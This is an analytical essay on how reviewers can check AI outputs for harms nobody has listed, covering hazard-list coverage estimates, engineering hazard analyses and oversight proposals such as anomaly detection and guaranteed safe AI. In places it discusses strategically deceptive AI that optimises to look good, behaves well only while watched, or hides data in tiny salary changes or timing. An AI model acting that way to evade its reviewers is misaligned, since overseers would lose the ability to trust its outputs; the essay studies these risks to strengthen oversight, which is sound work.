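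Wentworth admitted that he had cherry-picked the example, so being right about it would only weakly support his wider view. Sam Marks, another commenter, suggested the fairer test of investigating many top-rated products and counting how many have significant side effects that buyers' opinions don't reflect. Wentworth agreed that this would test his view but said the research would be very costly.

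### A refrigerator, a failed project, a paper and some code

Two years later, in the comments under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth claimed that most real-world problems are outside NP and gave four examples. All four are hard to check, but for different reasons.

A shopper might want the refrigerator that is best by their own long-term values. Wentworth says he could not write a formal test for this, even with a perfect simulation of himself, because neither his stated preferences nor his choices are the same as his long-term values. If an AI system gave him a proof that one refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about his values. The check fails here because the values are unclear. The shopper can look up facts such as energy use, but still has to decide how much each one matters.

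A commenter objects that "choose a refrigerator" is not a computational problem, because nobody can state it exactly enough for complexity classes to apply. If the shopper could write down a quick scoring function, they could easily score all 40 refrigerators in the shop and pick the highest. The objection is correct, so Wentworth can't use the refrigerator to show that ordinary problems lie outside NP, and nobody can use P ≠ NP to show that refrigerators are easy to judge. Someone who only wants to avoid a refrigerator that catches fire can also manage with a much rougher idea of their values than someone who wants the best one.

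In the next example, 100 workers each make one part of a product that works only if every part is right. The product fails, and a worker wants to know whether their own part caused the failure but lacks the information to tell. If each worker independently gets their part right 99% of the time, the product works only about 37% of the time, and a failure raises the chance that a particular worker made a mistake from 1% to just 1.6%. Engineers could take the product apart and test every piece, but Wentworth notes that this would be a large and expensive project.

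The reader of the biology paper also lacks information. The paper claims that FoxO, a family of proteins, mediates inflammation during a kind of skull surgery, and repeating the experiment might supply some of the missing evidence.

The last example is a contractor who delivers a large amount of C code for an app. The customer wants to know that the code does what they want and has no security holes. *Computation* is part of the difficulty, because the code may have far too many possible inputs to test one by one. Formal verification tools can sometimes prove that a program meets a specification for all inputs. But Wentworth says that writing the specification can take at least as much work as writing the code, and that he often doesn't understand what he wants well enough to write it. He would also expect a security expert to distrust the tool's assumptions. For example, a perfect proof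 that the payroll totals match the ledger would not show who can read the log. So the customer may lack information and a clear idea of what they want, as well as computing power.

A faster computer would therefore help with part of one example and do little for the other three. How hard a check is also depends on how much of the work the reviewer judges at once. A programmer in the thread says that one step of a larger task is hard to follow when a colleague writes it, and would rather have written it personally. Reviewing a colleague's completed task is much quicker than writing it. But the programmer often can't tell whether the feature was worth building without seeing the full project plan, and is even less sure whether the company is going in the right direction.

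### When a hidden defect matters

Suppose a one-hose air conditioner cools a room by 3°C and a two-hose model would cool it by 5°C. Someone who buys the one-hose model because they don't know about infiltration gets 2°C less cooling than they could have. But someone who refused to buy anything they couldn't fully check would get no cooling at all, unless they could build an air conditioner. Shah similarly says he doesn't much care whether a refrigerator has unnoticed flaws, unless making a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Wentworth's examples of household goods show that delegation often gives people less than they could have had, but not that people would be better off without it.

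That defence works best when the worst outcome is a disappointing purchase. A reviewer can also reject an output that could do serious harm, but one missed hazard may outweigh all the benefits. In reply to Xu, Wentworth makes a narrower claim that does not depend on most products being bad: if people's survival depends on even one property of an AI system that they can't verify, they can't safely delegate the job of making the system safe. His candidates for such a property include whether the system is strategically deceptive and whether its idea of "human" extends to new situations in the same way as ours.

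This seems to be the stronger form of his argument. Suppose an output needs 20 properties to be safe, and reviewers can confirm 19 with certainty but can't check the last, which they think is 90% likely to be present. They can then be at most 90% confident that the output is safe, however easy the other checks were.

Xu replies that strategic deception can take many forms and reviewers can detect some of them. Detecting these gives developers some information about what their training methods tend to produce, so they can change the methods or stop. But he also thinks the chance of finding everything that could be fatal is pretty low with current understanding. He and Wentworth may therefore disagree more about the value of partial checks than about the danger.

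Wentworth accepts that there is a limit to how bad hidden defects in ordinary industries can be, because a disaster would be obvious. He expects AI to be different, since a much more capable system that optimises for human approval could put its effort into looking good. If so, the absence of visible disasters would be poor evidence of safety. This argument depends on the system being able to hide its failures, which an ordinary manufacturer can do only to a limited extent.

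### What reviews, returns and reputation correct

Buyers can return a product, warn others or avoid the seller next time, so they don't have to find every fault before they pay. But somebody first has to notice the harm and trace it to the product. Air conditioner owners could feel that the rest of the house was hot but still gave the machine five stars.

Wentworth argues that regulation moves this problem from the consumer to the regulator, and that a fault does not become obvious just because time passes. Christiano is more hopeful, and thinks buyers may once have underestimated infiltration but better ratings and reviews are gradually correcting this. Wirecutter did eventually make a two-hose machine its top pick. The correction took years, which matters little for an air conditioner, and came partly from people with more expertise than the typical buyer.

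Some faults take much longer to show. An engineer with 45 years' experience lists ideas that looked good until after huge investment, including zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil. Another commenter thinks much AI safety research will be easier to judge, because tests give quick feedback on code and people can check proofs. The engineer hopes so, but says that designs hardly ever behave as expected in real use, and that the first serious attempt to align a superhuman AI has to work.

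Finding a harm early may not help if nobody can undo it. The company with the faulty payroll function can delete the logging line in a minute, but it can't recover password hashes that an outsider has already copied. Returns and reviews also do little about harms to people other than the buyer, such as pollution from making a chair.

Reputation is least useful against someone who builds it in order to abuse it. One commenter gives the example of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which investors had plenty of evidence to consider an excellent investment until it collapsed in 2022. An AI system that behaves well only while people are watching could build a similar record.

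The disagreement also affects policy. Before his test, Wentworth said that making AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause would help a lot if people usually notice problems. If the important problems are hard to notice, he expects liability to mostly produce AI systems whose harms are too subtle for anyone to sue over.

### Judging alignment proposals

Christiano and Wentworth had argued more directly about AI in a 2022 forum thread on using AI systems to do alignment research. They argued about whether people could judge a proposal for making AI safe more easily than they could write one. Jan Leike thought that if they couldn't, the field was in trouble anyway, because researchers would struggle to convince anyone that a good human proposal was worth implementing. Another commenter replied that people rarely write unsafe proposals designed to look safe, so reviewers can rely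 partly on a human author's good intentions.

Wentworth offered a counting argument. Of all the possible ten-page documents that a human reviewer would consider good alignment proposals, he expects only an exponentially small fraction to be good, because actually being good is a further complicated requirement. Another commenter gave an illustration in which 2²⁰⁰ documents look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct, so a promising document picked at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct. For a correct document to be a likely pick, something other than the reviewer's approval has to favour the correct ones.

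Christiano answered that the same argument applies to proposals written by people, and would imply that almost all persuasive human work on alignment is bad. He thought this "kind of true and kind of not true", and preferred to ask what would happen if someone delegated the work to sociopathic humans. Wentworth replied that people have some insight into how they reached their own conclusions, so they can trust the process as well as the result. An AI system may reason very differently from us, and could more easily fake an explanation that people can follow.

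The counting argument is useful mainly as a warning. Nobody picks proposals at random, and the count doesn't measure how strongly a particular generator favours true ideas over persuasive ones. The argument does show that if a generator doesn't favour true ideas, reviewers can't correct for this by choosing whichever proposal looks best to them.

Christiano thought fooling people was obviously easier than doing good work in a short review, but in a long one, with equally well-informed critics pointing out holes, he expected good work to become easier fairly quickly. He also insisted that the reviewers' skill largely determines whether people can delegate alignment research to machines, and Wentworth agreed that this was a crux of their disagreement. Leike doubted that unaided reviewers could reliably reject every bad proposal, but was more optimistic about reviewers assisted by AI.

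A commenter used AES, a widely trusted encryption standard, to question Christiano's comparison with ciphers. Researchers spent decades discovering the kinds of attack that a good cipher must resist. The commenter guessed that designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps a tenth as much work. Christiano is probably right that recognising an attack is easier than inventing it, but a reviewer can't recognise an attack until somebody has invented it, so the effort of an open check has to include inventing the attacks.

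## What a complete list of hazards would require

Once somebody has invented an attack, anyone can write it down and test for it. Engineers and security researchers have built up hazard lists this way for decades, so that reviewers don't have to start from scratch. If a list contained every way an output could do serious harm, with a reliable test for each, checking for unspecified harms would become a long but routine check against a known specification.

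A complete list of hazards would need a concept for every kind of harm. MITRE could not add the logging of secrets to its catalogue until somebody had recognized it as a kind of fault. People may also apply a concept in one place and forget to apply it in another. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), a paper on software testing, mentions the theft of $31 million in July 2017 from Ethereum, a blockchain platform. The protocol had a formal proof of soundness, but the thief exploited a flaw in its implementation.

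Each concept would also need a test. Adding "gives managers a false picture of the payroll" to a list is easy, but nobody has a procedure that finds every case of it.

The reviewer would have to know where the payroll code will run and who will have access to it, which the code alone doesn't show. The reviewer would also have to foresee any changes after the review.

Finally, the list would have to cover combinations of features that are harmless individually. Suppose the function writes one file with staff numbers and names, and another with staff numbers and pay. Neither file alone shows what a named person earns, but someone with both can look up every colleague's pay. A program with 100 individually harmless features has 4,950 pairs of features and 161,700 triples. At a minute each, checking the pairs would take about two working weeks, and checking the triples would take more than a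 year. A reviewer can skip many of these combinations because most features are unrelated, but doing so requires a rule for which features can interact, and that rule can also be wrong.

### What a pass is worth

An incomplete list can still reduce risk. Let p be the chance that an output is harmful before the check, c the list's coverage, and d the detection rate, meaning the chance that the test for a listed hazard finds it when it is there. If each harmful output has just one hazard, the tests catch a share cd of harmful outputs and miss the rest, so

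chance that an output is harmful after it passes = p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd)

The top line is the share of all outputs that are harmful and pass, and the bottom line is the share that pass.

Take p = 0.05, c = 0.9 and d = 0.95. Of 100,000 outputs, 5,000 are harmful, and 4,500 of those have a listed hazard. The tests catch 4,275 harmful outputs and miss 725. Since 95,725 outputs pass, the check reduces the risk from 5% to about 0.76%. Even perfect tests would reduce it only to about 0.52%, because 500 of the 725 missed outputs have hazards that are not on the list.

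Now suppose the company switches to a generator whose harms are all missing from the list. Then c = 0 and the formula gives 5%, the same risk as before the check. Coverage therefore depends on the generator as well as the list. A list with 199 of 200 known hazards (99.5%) has zero coverage for a generator whose only fault is an unlisted one, logging secrets.

The detection rate is also uncertain, because a reviewer may apply a good test badly. In one experiment with human reviewers, a security checklist did not improve detection.

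Adding entries can raise coverage, but every extra test may also reject harmless outputs. If 200 tests each give a false alarm on 1% of harmless outputs, independently of one another, about 87% of harmless outputs will fail at least one test (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Among 1,000 outputs, 50 of them harmful, the reviewer would have to clear about 823 harmless ones to get roughly 43 correct detections. A reviewer who sees 19 false alarms for every real one will probably start to dismiss real ones as well, which lowers d.

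For the 200 tests together to reject no more than 5% of harmless outputs, each test could wrongly reject only about one in 3,900. Fewer harmless outputs are rejected if the tests tend to err on the same ones, and a second, more careful test can reverse some of the wrong rejections. But with one test for each of the 4,950 pairs, and the same 1% error rate, almost no harmless outputs would pass.

### Estimating what the list leaves out

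The formula needs a value for c, and nobody can get one by counting the entries on the list. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed, and two of their methods also apply to hazards.

The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, can be used to estimate how many future incidents will be of new types. If a company has records of 400 incidents, sorted by type, and 12 of the types appear only once, the estimate is 12/400, or 3%. The reason is that if each incident in turn is treated as the last to arrive, 12 of the 400 are of a type not found among the other 399. If the company's list has an entry for every type in the records, it would cover an estimated 97% or so of future incidents.

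Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose using this estimate to decide when software is ready for release. They treat each report from a beta test, in which users try the software before its general release, as a random draw from what users will experience. They call the result an upper bound because it counts every type seen once as a sign of unseen types, even ordinary types that happened to turn up only once. The bound holds only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs, 25 reports gave an average estimate of 29.3%, against a true figure of 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of the runs.

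The estimate also applies only to the version that people tested. Suppose the program crashes at sign-in for every tester. All 400 reports are then of the same type, and the estimate for new types is 0%. That is correct until somebody fixes the crash and users reach the rest of the program, where they may find any number of new bugs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas claim only that each estimate is valid for the software as it stood. Similarly, if a new AI model makes different mistakes from the old one, the 400 incidents are poor evidence about its outputs.

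Other assumptions can fail even when the generator stays the same. Incidents may come in clusters. A company that divides "secrets in logs" into ten types by kind of secret will also have more types seen only once. The records have to reflect how often each harm occurs, and public bug archives usually don't, because people tend to file a bug once however many users encounter it. The 3% is a share of incidents, so a fault that misprints a date counts as much as one that kills somebody.

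For unspecified harms, the worst gap is probably that nobody records a harm they haven't noticed. If half of the company's harmful outputs do damage that no one traces back to them, and the list omits that damage, the list covers less than half of all the harmful outputs, not 97%.

Böhme uses the same estimate for fuzzing, in which a tool generates huge numbers of inputs to make a program fail. In his framework, a "species" can be a path through the program or a kind of error. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate is useful even if no error has appeared. An input that exposed an error would then be the first of its species, so the chance that the next input exposes one can't be higher than the chance that it belongs to a new species.

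Böhme tested the approach on six security-critical programs, fuzzing them for a total of 8.2 months, and reports fairly low bias. This is encouraging because the fuzzer learns from earlier inputs rather than sampling at random. But the guarantee covers only errors the tool can detect, and an attacker may choose inputs that a fuzzer would almost never generate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies similar reasoning to machine learning, and also counts situations that appear in the data too rarely for a system to handle them reliably.

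*Capture–recapture* needs only two reviewers and one piece of work. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's flaws. If that reviewer also found half of all the flaws, there must be about 30 in total:

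20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain.

This assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that there are 50 flaws, and ten are so obvious that both reviewers always find them. Each reviewer also finds a random quarter of the other 40. Each then finds about 20 flaws, with 12 or 13 in common, so the estimate is about 32 instead of 50. Flaws that both reviewers are certain to miss don't affect the calculation, however many there are. If the reviewers have different specialities, they find few flaws in common and the estimate is too high.

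Statisticians have several models for estimating how many flaws reviewers have missed. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them by whether they allow flaws to differ in how easy they are to find, and reviewers to differ in skill. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. None of this corrects for a blind spot that all the reviewers share. That seems a particular danger when a company uses several instances of one AI model to review code, since they are likely to miss many of the same flaws. The estimate of remaining flaws might then be low only because the reviewers are alike.

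### When two teams analyse the same system

Engineers also have methods for listing hazards before anything goes wrong. In a *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, a team goes through a design part by part and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each quantity. For "no flow" in a chemical plant's pipe, the team asks what could block the pipe and what would happen next. For the payroll function, the team would probably find the password hashes by applying "more" to the data in the log.

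In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team divides a process into steps and identifies how each could fail. The team scores every failure for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores to decide which to address first. FMEA could easily miss the logging line, because the line does exactly what its author intended. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, also point out that the scores are only rankings, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying them therefore has no clear meaning. A failure with severity 3 and probability 8 gets the same priority as one with severity 8 and probability 3, if both are equally hard to detect.

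*Systems-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, starts from unacceptable losses and works back to their causes. The team maps who or what controls each part of the system, then asks which control actions would be unsafe, for example because they come too late. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends it for advanced AI because hazards may come from how people and organisations use a model as well as from the model itself. According to the paper, it is impossible to be highly certain that a list includes every significant risk unless a systematic method was used. But comparisons between lists suggest that using one isn't enough for such certainty either.

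In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues had two teams analyse the same London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each team had five people, matched by profession, and both worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks. One team spent six hours on a health-care version of FMEA. The other spent two hours on SWIFT, a structured form of brainstorming in which facilitators ask "what if?" at each step.

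The FMEA team listed 72 risks and the SWIFT team listed 61. Only 16 of the FMEA team's risks had a full match on the SWIFT list, and 14 had a partial match. The FMEA team marked 12 risks for further analysis with its highest rating. None of those 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven, including recording an incorrect dose, had no match.

Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and used capture–recapture to estimate that there may be 190 risks in total. The teams had found about 110 different risks between them, so a combined list would be missing about 80. The estimate could be too high if the methods steered the teams towards different kinds of risk, but it also leaves out any risks that both teams were bound to miss.

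There was at least one such gap. The diagram covered only work under the service's own control, but earlier interviews and incident investigations had strongly indicated that the most serious risks arise when patients move between services. Both lists largely ignored these risks. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics take blood samples. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. This is probably the study's clearest warning, because the participants knew the service well and still couldn't tell that something important was missing.

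Using the same method does not produce the same list either. At two English teaching hospitals, two teams each used FMEA to examine how staff give the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They divided the process into the same five main steps and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. A simple capture–recapture estimate based on this overlap puts the total at about 147 possible failures, of which the teams had together found 83.

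Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' work with three years of incident reports from the hospitals. This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring coverage directly. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most common problem in the reports, so the main hazard the teams missed was already in the hospitals' own records.

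With only 22 incidents, the true share could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%, and staff do not report everything that goes wrong. But if c is 0.59 instead of 0.9 in the earlier calculation, an output that passes has a 2.3% chance of being harmful, three times as high as before.

Some methods may do better than others. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people who used STPA scored 12% higher for effectiveness than people who used FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer on average. They scored 21% higher than people who used fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the faults that could combine to cause it. However, a method can outperform the others and still miss many hazards. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that it is generally difficult to tell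 whether a method finds every cause of a hazard. Researchers could compare a method's results with hazards reported over a system's lifetime, as Shebl and colleagues did on a small scale, but often they only compare methods with each other.

Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods with records of past incidents. Few radiotherapy studies seem to do so. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single method.

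### Unknown hazards in automated driving

Makers of automated vehicles have had to openly acknowledge that their lists of hazards are incomplete, because nobody can write down everything that might happen on a road. An older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers vehicles that are dangerous even when every part works as specified. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of plates of ice falling from a lorry in front. The car's sensors may fail to detect the ice properly, or its designers may have specified a poor manoeuvre for avoiding it.

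The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone has identified them. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard aims to minimize the set of hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified, which engineers often call "unknown unsafe". Once a test drive or simulation reveals one of these scenarios, it becomes a known hazard, and engineers can evaluate it and change the design.

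Under the standard, a manufacturer sets criteria for acceptable risk, then has to provide evidence that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios meets them. It doesn't have to find every unknown scenario. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), this evidence has to come from statistics-based testing, whereas the manufacturer must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a requirement to monitor vehicles in use after release, which includes checking whether the earlier estimate of the remaining risk was accurate.

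ISO 21448 thus treats unknown hazards as a quantity to keep below a limit, so nobody has to name them. If test vehicles drive n kilometres in conditions like those on real roads without a hazardous event, the true rate of such events is below about 3/n per kilometre with 95% confidence. To show that they happen less than once in 100 million kilometres, a manufacturer would need to drive about 300 million kilometres without one. Strictly speaking, the count starts again if the software then changes in a way that matters.

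Reviewers of AI outputs could use the same approach when they can test many outputs under realistic conditions and recognise a harm when it occurs. Road testing has advantages here because ISO 21448 counts only physical injury and damage to people's health as harm. An open check may also have to find damage to property, privacy or institutions that takes years to show. The standard also excludes cybersecurity threats, according to the scope statement in the Swedish edition, ISO's *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten* (2022). An adversarial generator would target the scenarios that testers have missed, whereas ordinary traffic produces them only by chance.

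Even for cars, ISO 21448 leaves a lot undecided. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* notes that the standard does not give the number of hazardous scenarios or how often they occur, and instead suggests 16 methods of evaluating residual risk. Putze and colleagues found that the standard uses "hazardous behaviour" to define "hazard" and several other terms, but never defines "hazardous behaviour" itself. They argue that, as a result, even the safety property the standard is about has no clear definition, and they propose to repair the chain of definitions by starting from harm. These gaps matter in practice because UN rules for approving automated lane-keeping systems require assessors to be competent in ISO 21448.

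### Listing only the catastrophes

One might reply that a list needs to cover only catastrophic outcomes, which are few. A reviewer trying to prevent an epidemic or a power grid collapse doesn't need an entry for every misprinted date. A short list of outcomes would also avoid many disputes about what counts as harm. STPA starts from a similar list of unacceptable losses.

But the reviewer has to judge an output before its consequences happen. For the payroll function, one harmful outcome is that outsiders obtain employees' passwords. The code could cause this through a log, an error message, a temporary file that it never deletes, a badly protected backup or the order of the rows in the export file. If an outcome takes six steps, and there are ten ways to carry out each one, there are a million routes to it. The most direct test for the outcome would be to use the output and see what happens,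 but that could cause the harm the review is meant to prevent. So the reviewer needs a list of routes to test for.

In the formula, a list of outcomes can have full coverage and still have a low detection rate. Suppose the reviewer's tests cover 40% of the routes that harmful outputs take, and catch 95% of the outputs on those routes. Then c = 1 and d = 0.38, and with p = 0.05 the risk after a pass is about 3.2%. Listing the routes as separate hazards would give c = 0.4 and d = 0.95 but the same risk, because c and d enter the formula only as the product cd.

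Rare outcomes are also hard to rule out by testing, even when testers know which outcome to look for. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much clean test results should change someone's mind. Suppose an AI model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of the prompts in some category, and a tester thinks the two rates equally likely. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the chance that the higher rate is correct falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%. Even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds of the higher rate if it were below about 1 in 70,000 and the lower rate were half that.

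Kaur does not claim that any particular category of catastrophe is that rare, because nobody has good figures. The calculation also assumes independent trials with ordinary prompts. Kaur uses invented numbers to show that a better test can provide much more evidence. If a team of attackers succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, one failed attack provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean answers in the 0.1% case. However, a team that good probably needs a fairly clear idea of how the harm would come about, which the reviewer in an open check lacks.

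The reply is most convincing when every route to a catastrophe has to go through one of a few steps. For example, every payroll leak has to put data somewhere an outsider can read. If the company lets the function write only one export file, with its rows in a fixed order, most of the leaks described above become impossible, including some that nobody on the review team has thought of. But such a rule is closer to an allow-list than to a list of hazards.

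## Specifying what is allowed instead of what is harmful

The rule that limits the payroll function to one export file specifies what the function may do instead of what it must not do. Several proposals for supervising AI systems use the same idea. They replace "is this harmful in any way?" with a question that a reviewer or a program can answer, such as whether the output has a permitted form, matches something trusted, or provably meets a safety condition. Somebody still has to decide what to permit, trust or prove.

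### Allow-lists and restricted formats

An *allow-list* names what is permitted and forbids everything else. For the payroll function, the company could permit reading three database columns (staff number, name and pay) and writing one file with those three values in each row, sorted by staff number. It can enforce the reading limit without looking at the code by running the function under a database account that can't access other columns. The function then never receives password hashes, so it can't copy them to a log, a backup or anywhere else, including places the company didn't think of.

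That is a lot of protection for little effort, but a harmful output can still fit the permitted format. If the function swaps two employees' pay, every row has the right form and the total still matches the ledger. A function that could still read the hashes could also hide them in permitted values. Suppose nobody would notice if it moved each of 1,000 salaries up or down by a penny. Even if the changes must keep the total the same, the pattern of ups and downs can carry more than 990 bits, enough for three hashes.

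To rule this out, somebody has to specify the correct value of each field as well as its format. Narrow formats work best when there are few enough permitted outputs for a person to think through them all. An AI system that can only approve or reject an expense claim can do much less harm than one that writes code, but it is also less useful.

An allow-list can also omit something harmless. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to write programs that check other AI agents' work. In one task, an agent at a bank had to submit a card application and record why a customer was closing an account. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a checking program whose allow-list left out a query that looks up a customer's past disputes, though the task permitted the query and it changes nothing in the bank's records. The program rejected all nine valid solutions in the hidden tests. The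 model had tried its program on a solution of its own, which did not use the query, and never confirmed that any valid solution would pass.

A mistake of this kind is likely to be noticed, unlike a hazard missing from a list, because people complain when a check blocks their work. But complaints also put pressure on the company to permit more. If the payroll team asks for a column of free-text notes, somebody has to decide whether the column could do harm, which is another open check.

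### Comparison with something trusted

A reviewer can catch swapped salaries by running the company's old and new export functions on last year's records and investigating every difference. Nobody has to write down the correct pay, because the old function supplies it.

The comparison only finds differences in the outputs the reviewer checks, so a reviewer who compares the export files but not the logs will miss the hashes. It also treats the old function's mistakes as correct. If the old function logged the passwords themselves, comparing the logs would flag the new version as different, even though it is safer. The comparison also can't check a feature that the old function never had.

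*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center, first looks for an explanation, in terms of an AI model's internal computations, of the model's behaviour in cases where people trust it. A program then tests whether the same explanation accounts for each new output, and flags the output if it doesn't. The center gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in front of a camera. The system could keep the diamond on the screen by keeping thieves out or by feeding the camera a false picture. The screen would look the same in both cases, but the explanation would differ.

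The method seems much better suited to deliberate flaws than to accidental ones. Suppose the AI model that writes the company's code often adds logging lines to help with debugging. If it added one to leak hashes, the computations behind that line would probably be unusual, and a good detector might flag it even if nobody had thought about logs. But the payroll fault is more likely to be an accident with an ordinary reason behind it, which would leave the detector with nothing to flag.

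Somebody also has to choose the trusted cases, which requires judging that their outputs were harmless, and that judgment is itself an open check. They also have to decide how unusual a reason must be before it counts, since a change in tax rules, for example, might lead the model to write code in an unfamiliar but harmless way. In practice, researchers often use cruder measures than a full explanation, such as how far the model's internal activity is from its activity on trusted cases. A large distance shows that the activity is unusual, but the output may still be harmless.

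### Penalties on side effects

Another approach is to discourage an AI system from changing things that its task doesn't require it to change. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a version called *attainable utility preservation* in 2019. It gives the system some auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue, and penalises actions that make it much more or less able to achieve them. A simple form of the adjusted reward is

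R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the system could achieve auxiliary goal i if it pursued that goal after taking action a. There are n auxiliary goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an AI system has to save this month's payroll file. Overwriting last month's file is slightly quicker than writing a new one, so it earns a slightly higher reward. The two auxiliary goals are restoring last month's file and storing another large file. With made-up values and λ = 1, the calculation is:

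| | Do nothing | Overwrite the old file | Write a new file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ability to restore last month's file | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Ability to store another large file | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Average change from doing nothing | 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Adjusted reward | 0 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

With the penalty, the system writes a new file. If λ were only 0.2, the adjusted rewards would be 0.92 for overwriting and 0.89 for a new file, so the system would still overwrite the old file.

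The designer does not have to foresee each kind of damage, because breaking or deleting something tends to affect many possible goals. Turner and colleagues found that even randomly chosen auxiliary goals could discourage damage in small simulated worlds. But the penalty would almost certainly miss the password leak. Writing hashes to a log uses very little disk space and leaves the system just as able to restore last month's file. Adding "log in as an employee" to the auxiliary goals wouldn't help much, because the system could already read the hashes before it logged them. The formula measures changes in the system's own abilities, so it doesn't count what the log lets other people do. A designer could count outsiders' abilities instead, but would then have to specify which outsiders and which abilities, and that comes close to naming the hazard.

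"Doing nothing" is also a questionable baseline. If the system does nothing on payday, nobody gets paid, so a penalty for departing from that baseline discourages the system from preventing a serious harm. Choosing a better baseline raises the same disagreements as choosing the default outcome in a definition of harm.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) presents a family of methods with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

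They argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance because testers may miss a serious fault. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

For the payroll function, the world model would have to describe how records move from the database into files, logs and backups, and who can read each of them. The specification could require that nothing the function writes depends on the password hashes. That is, if two databases have the same staff number, name and pay for everyone, the function must write exactly the same data for both. Computer scientists call conditions like this, which compare several runs of a program, *hyperproperties*, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow for them.

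This condition covers the log, the backup, the order of the rows and the altered pennies without mentioning any of them, so it is much better than a list of routes. But it covers only the outputs that the world model includes. If the model leaves out how long the function takes to run, the function could still signal the hashes through its timing. A function that swaps two salaries also satisfies the condition, because the swap has nothing to do with passwords.

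Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide. At level 3, people write formal conditions for limited properties. At level 7, the specification "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Only level 7 would turn an open check entirely into a specified one, and nobody knows how to write such a specification. In the paper's example of translating code from one programming language to another, the new program must behave like the old one and must not contain "specified classes of security vulnerabilities", so someone still has to list the hazards.

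The paper acknowledges how hard it is to specify harm in general. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. One could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. Substitutes that are easier to measure may track harm well in normal use but stop doing so once an AI system optimises for them. The paper responds that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI can help to write one, for example by finding cases in which two draft specifications disagree. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers another approach with the same problem, but it doesn't show that the problem can be solved.

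Another objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound accounts for errors in the model, but it may be weak. With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, it is only about 37%.

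The paper adds that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. That seems plausible, but a model that lets an AI system plan well may not be one that people can read and check. The paper acknowledges a possible trade-off between accuracy and readability when a model has to predict human behaviour. It suggests predicting less, by allowing each person a set of possible actions and requiring the verifier to prove safety for all of them. In the payroll case, the model could assume that anyone with access to the log might copy it. The faulty function would then fail verification without anyone having to guess what a particular employee would do, although some harmless designs would fail too.

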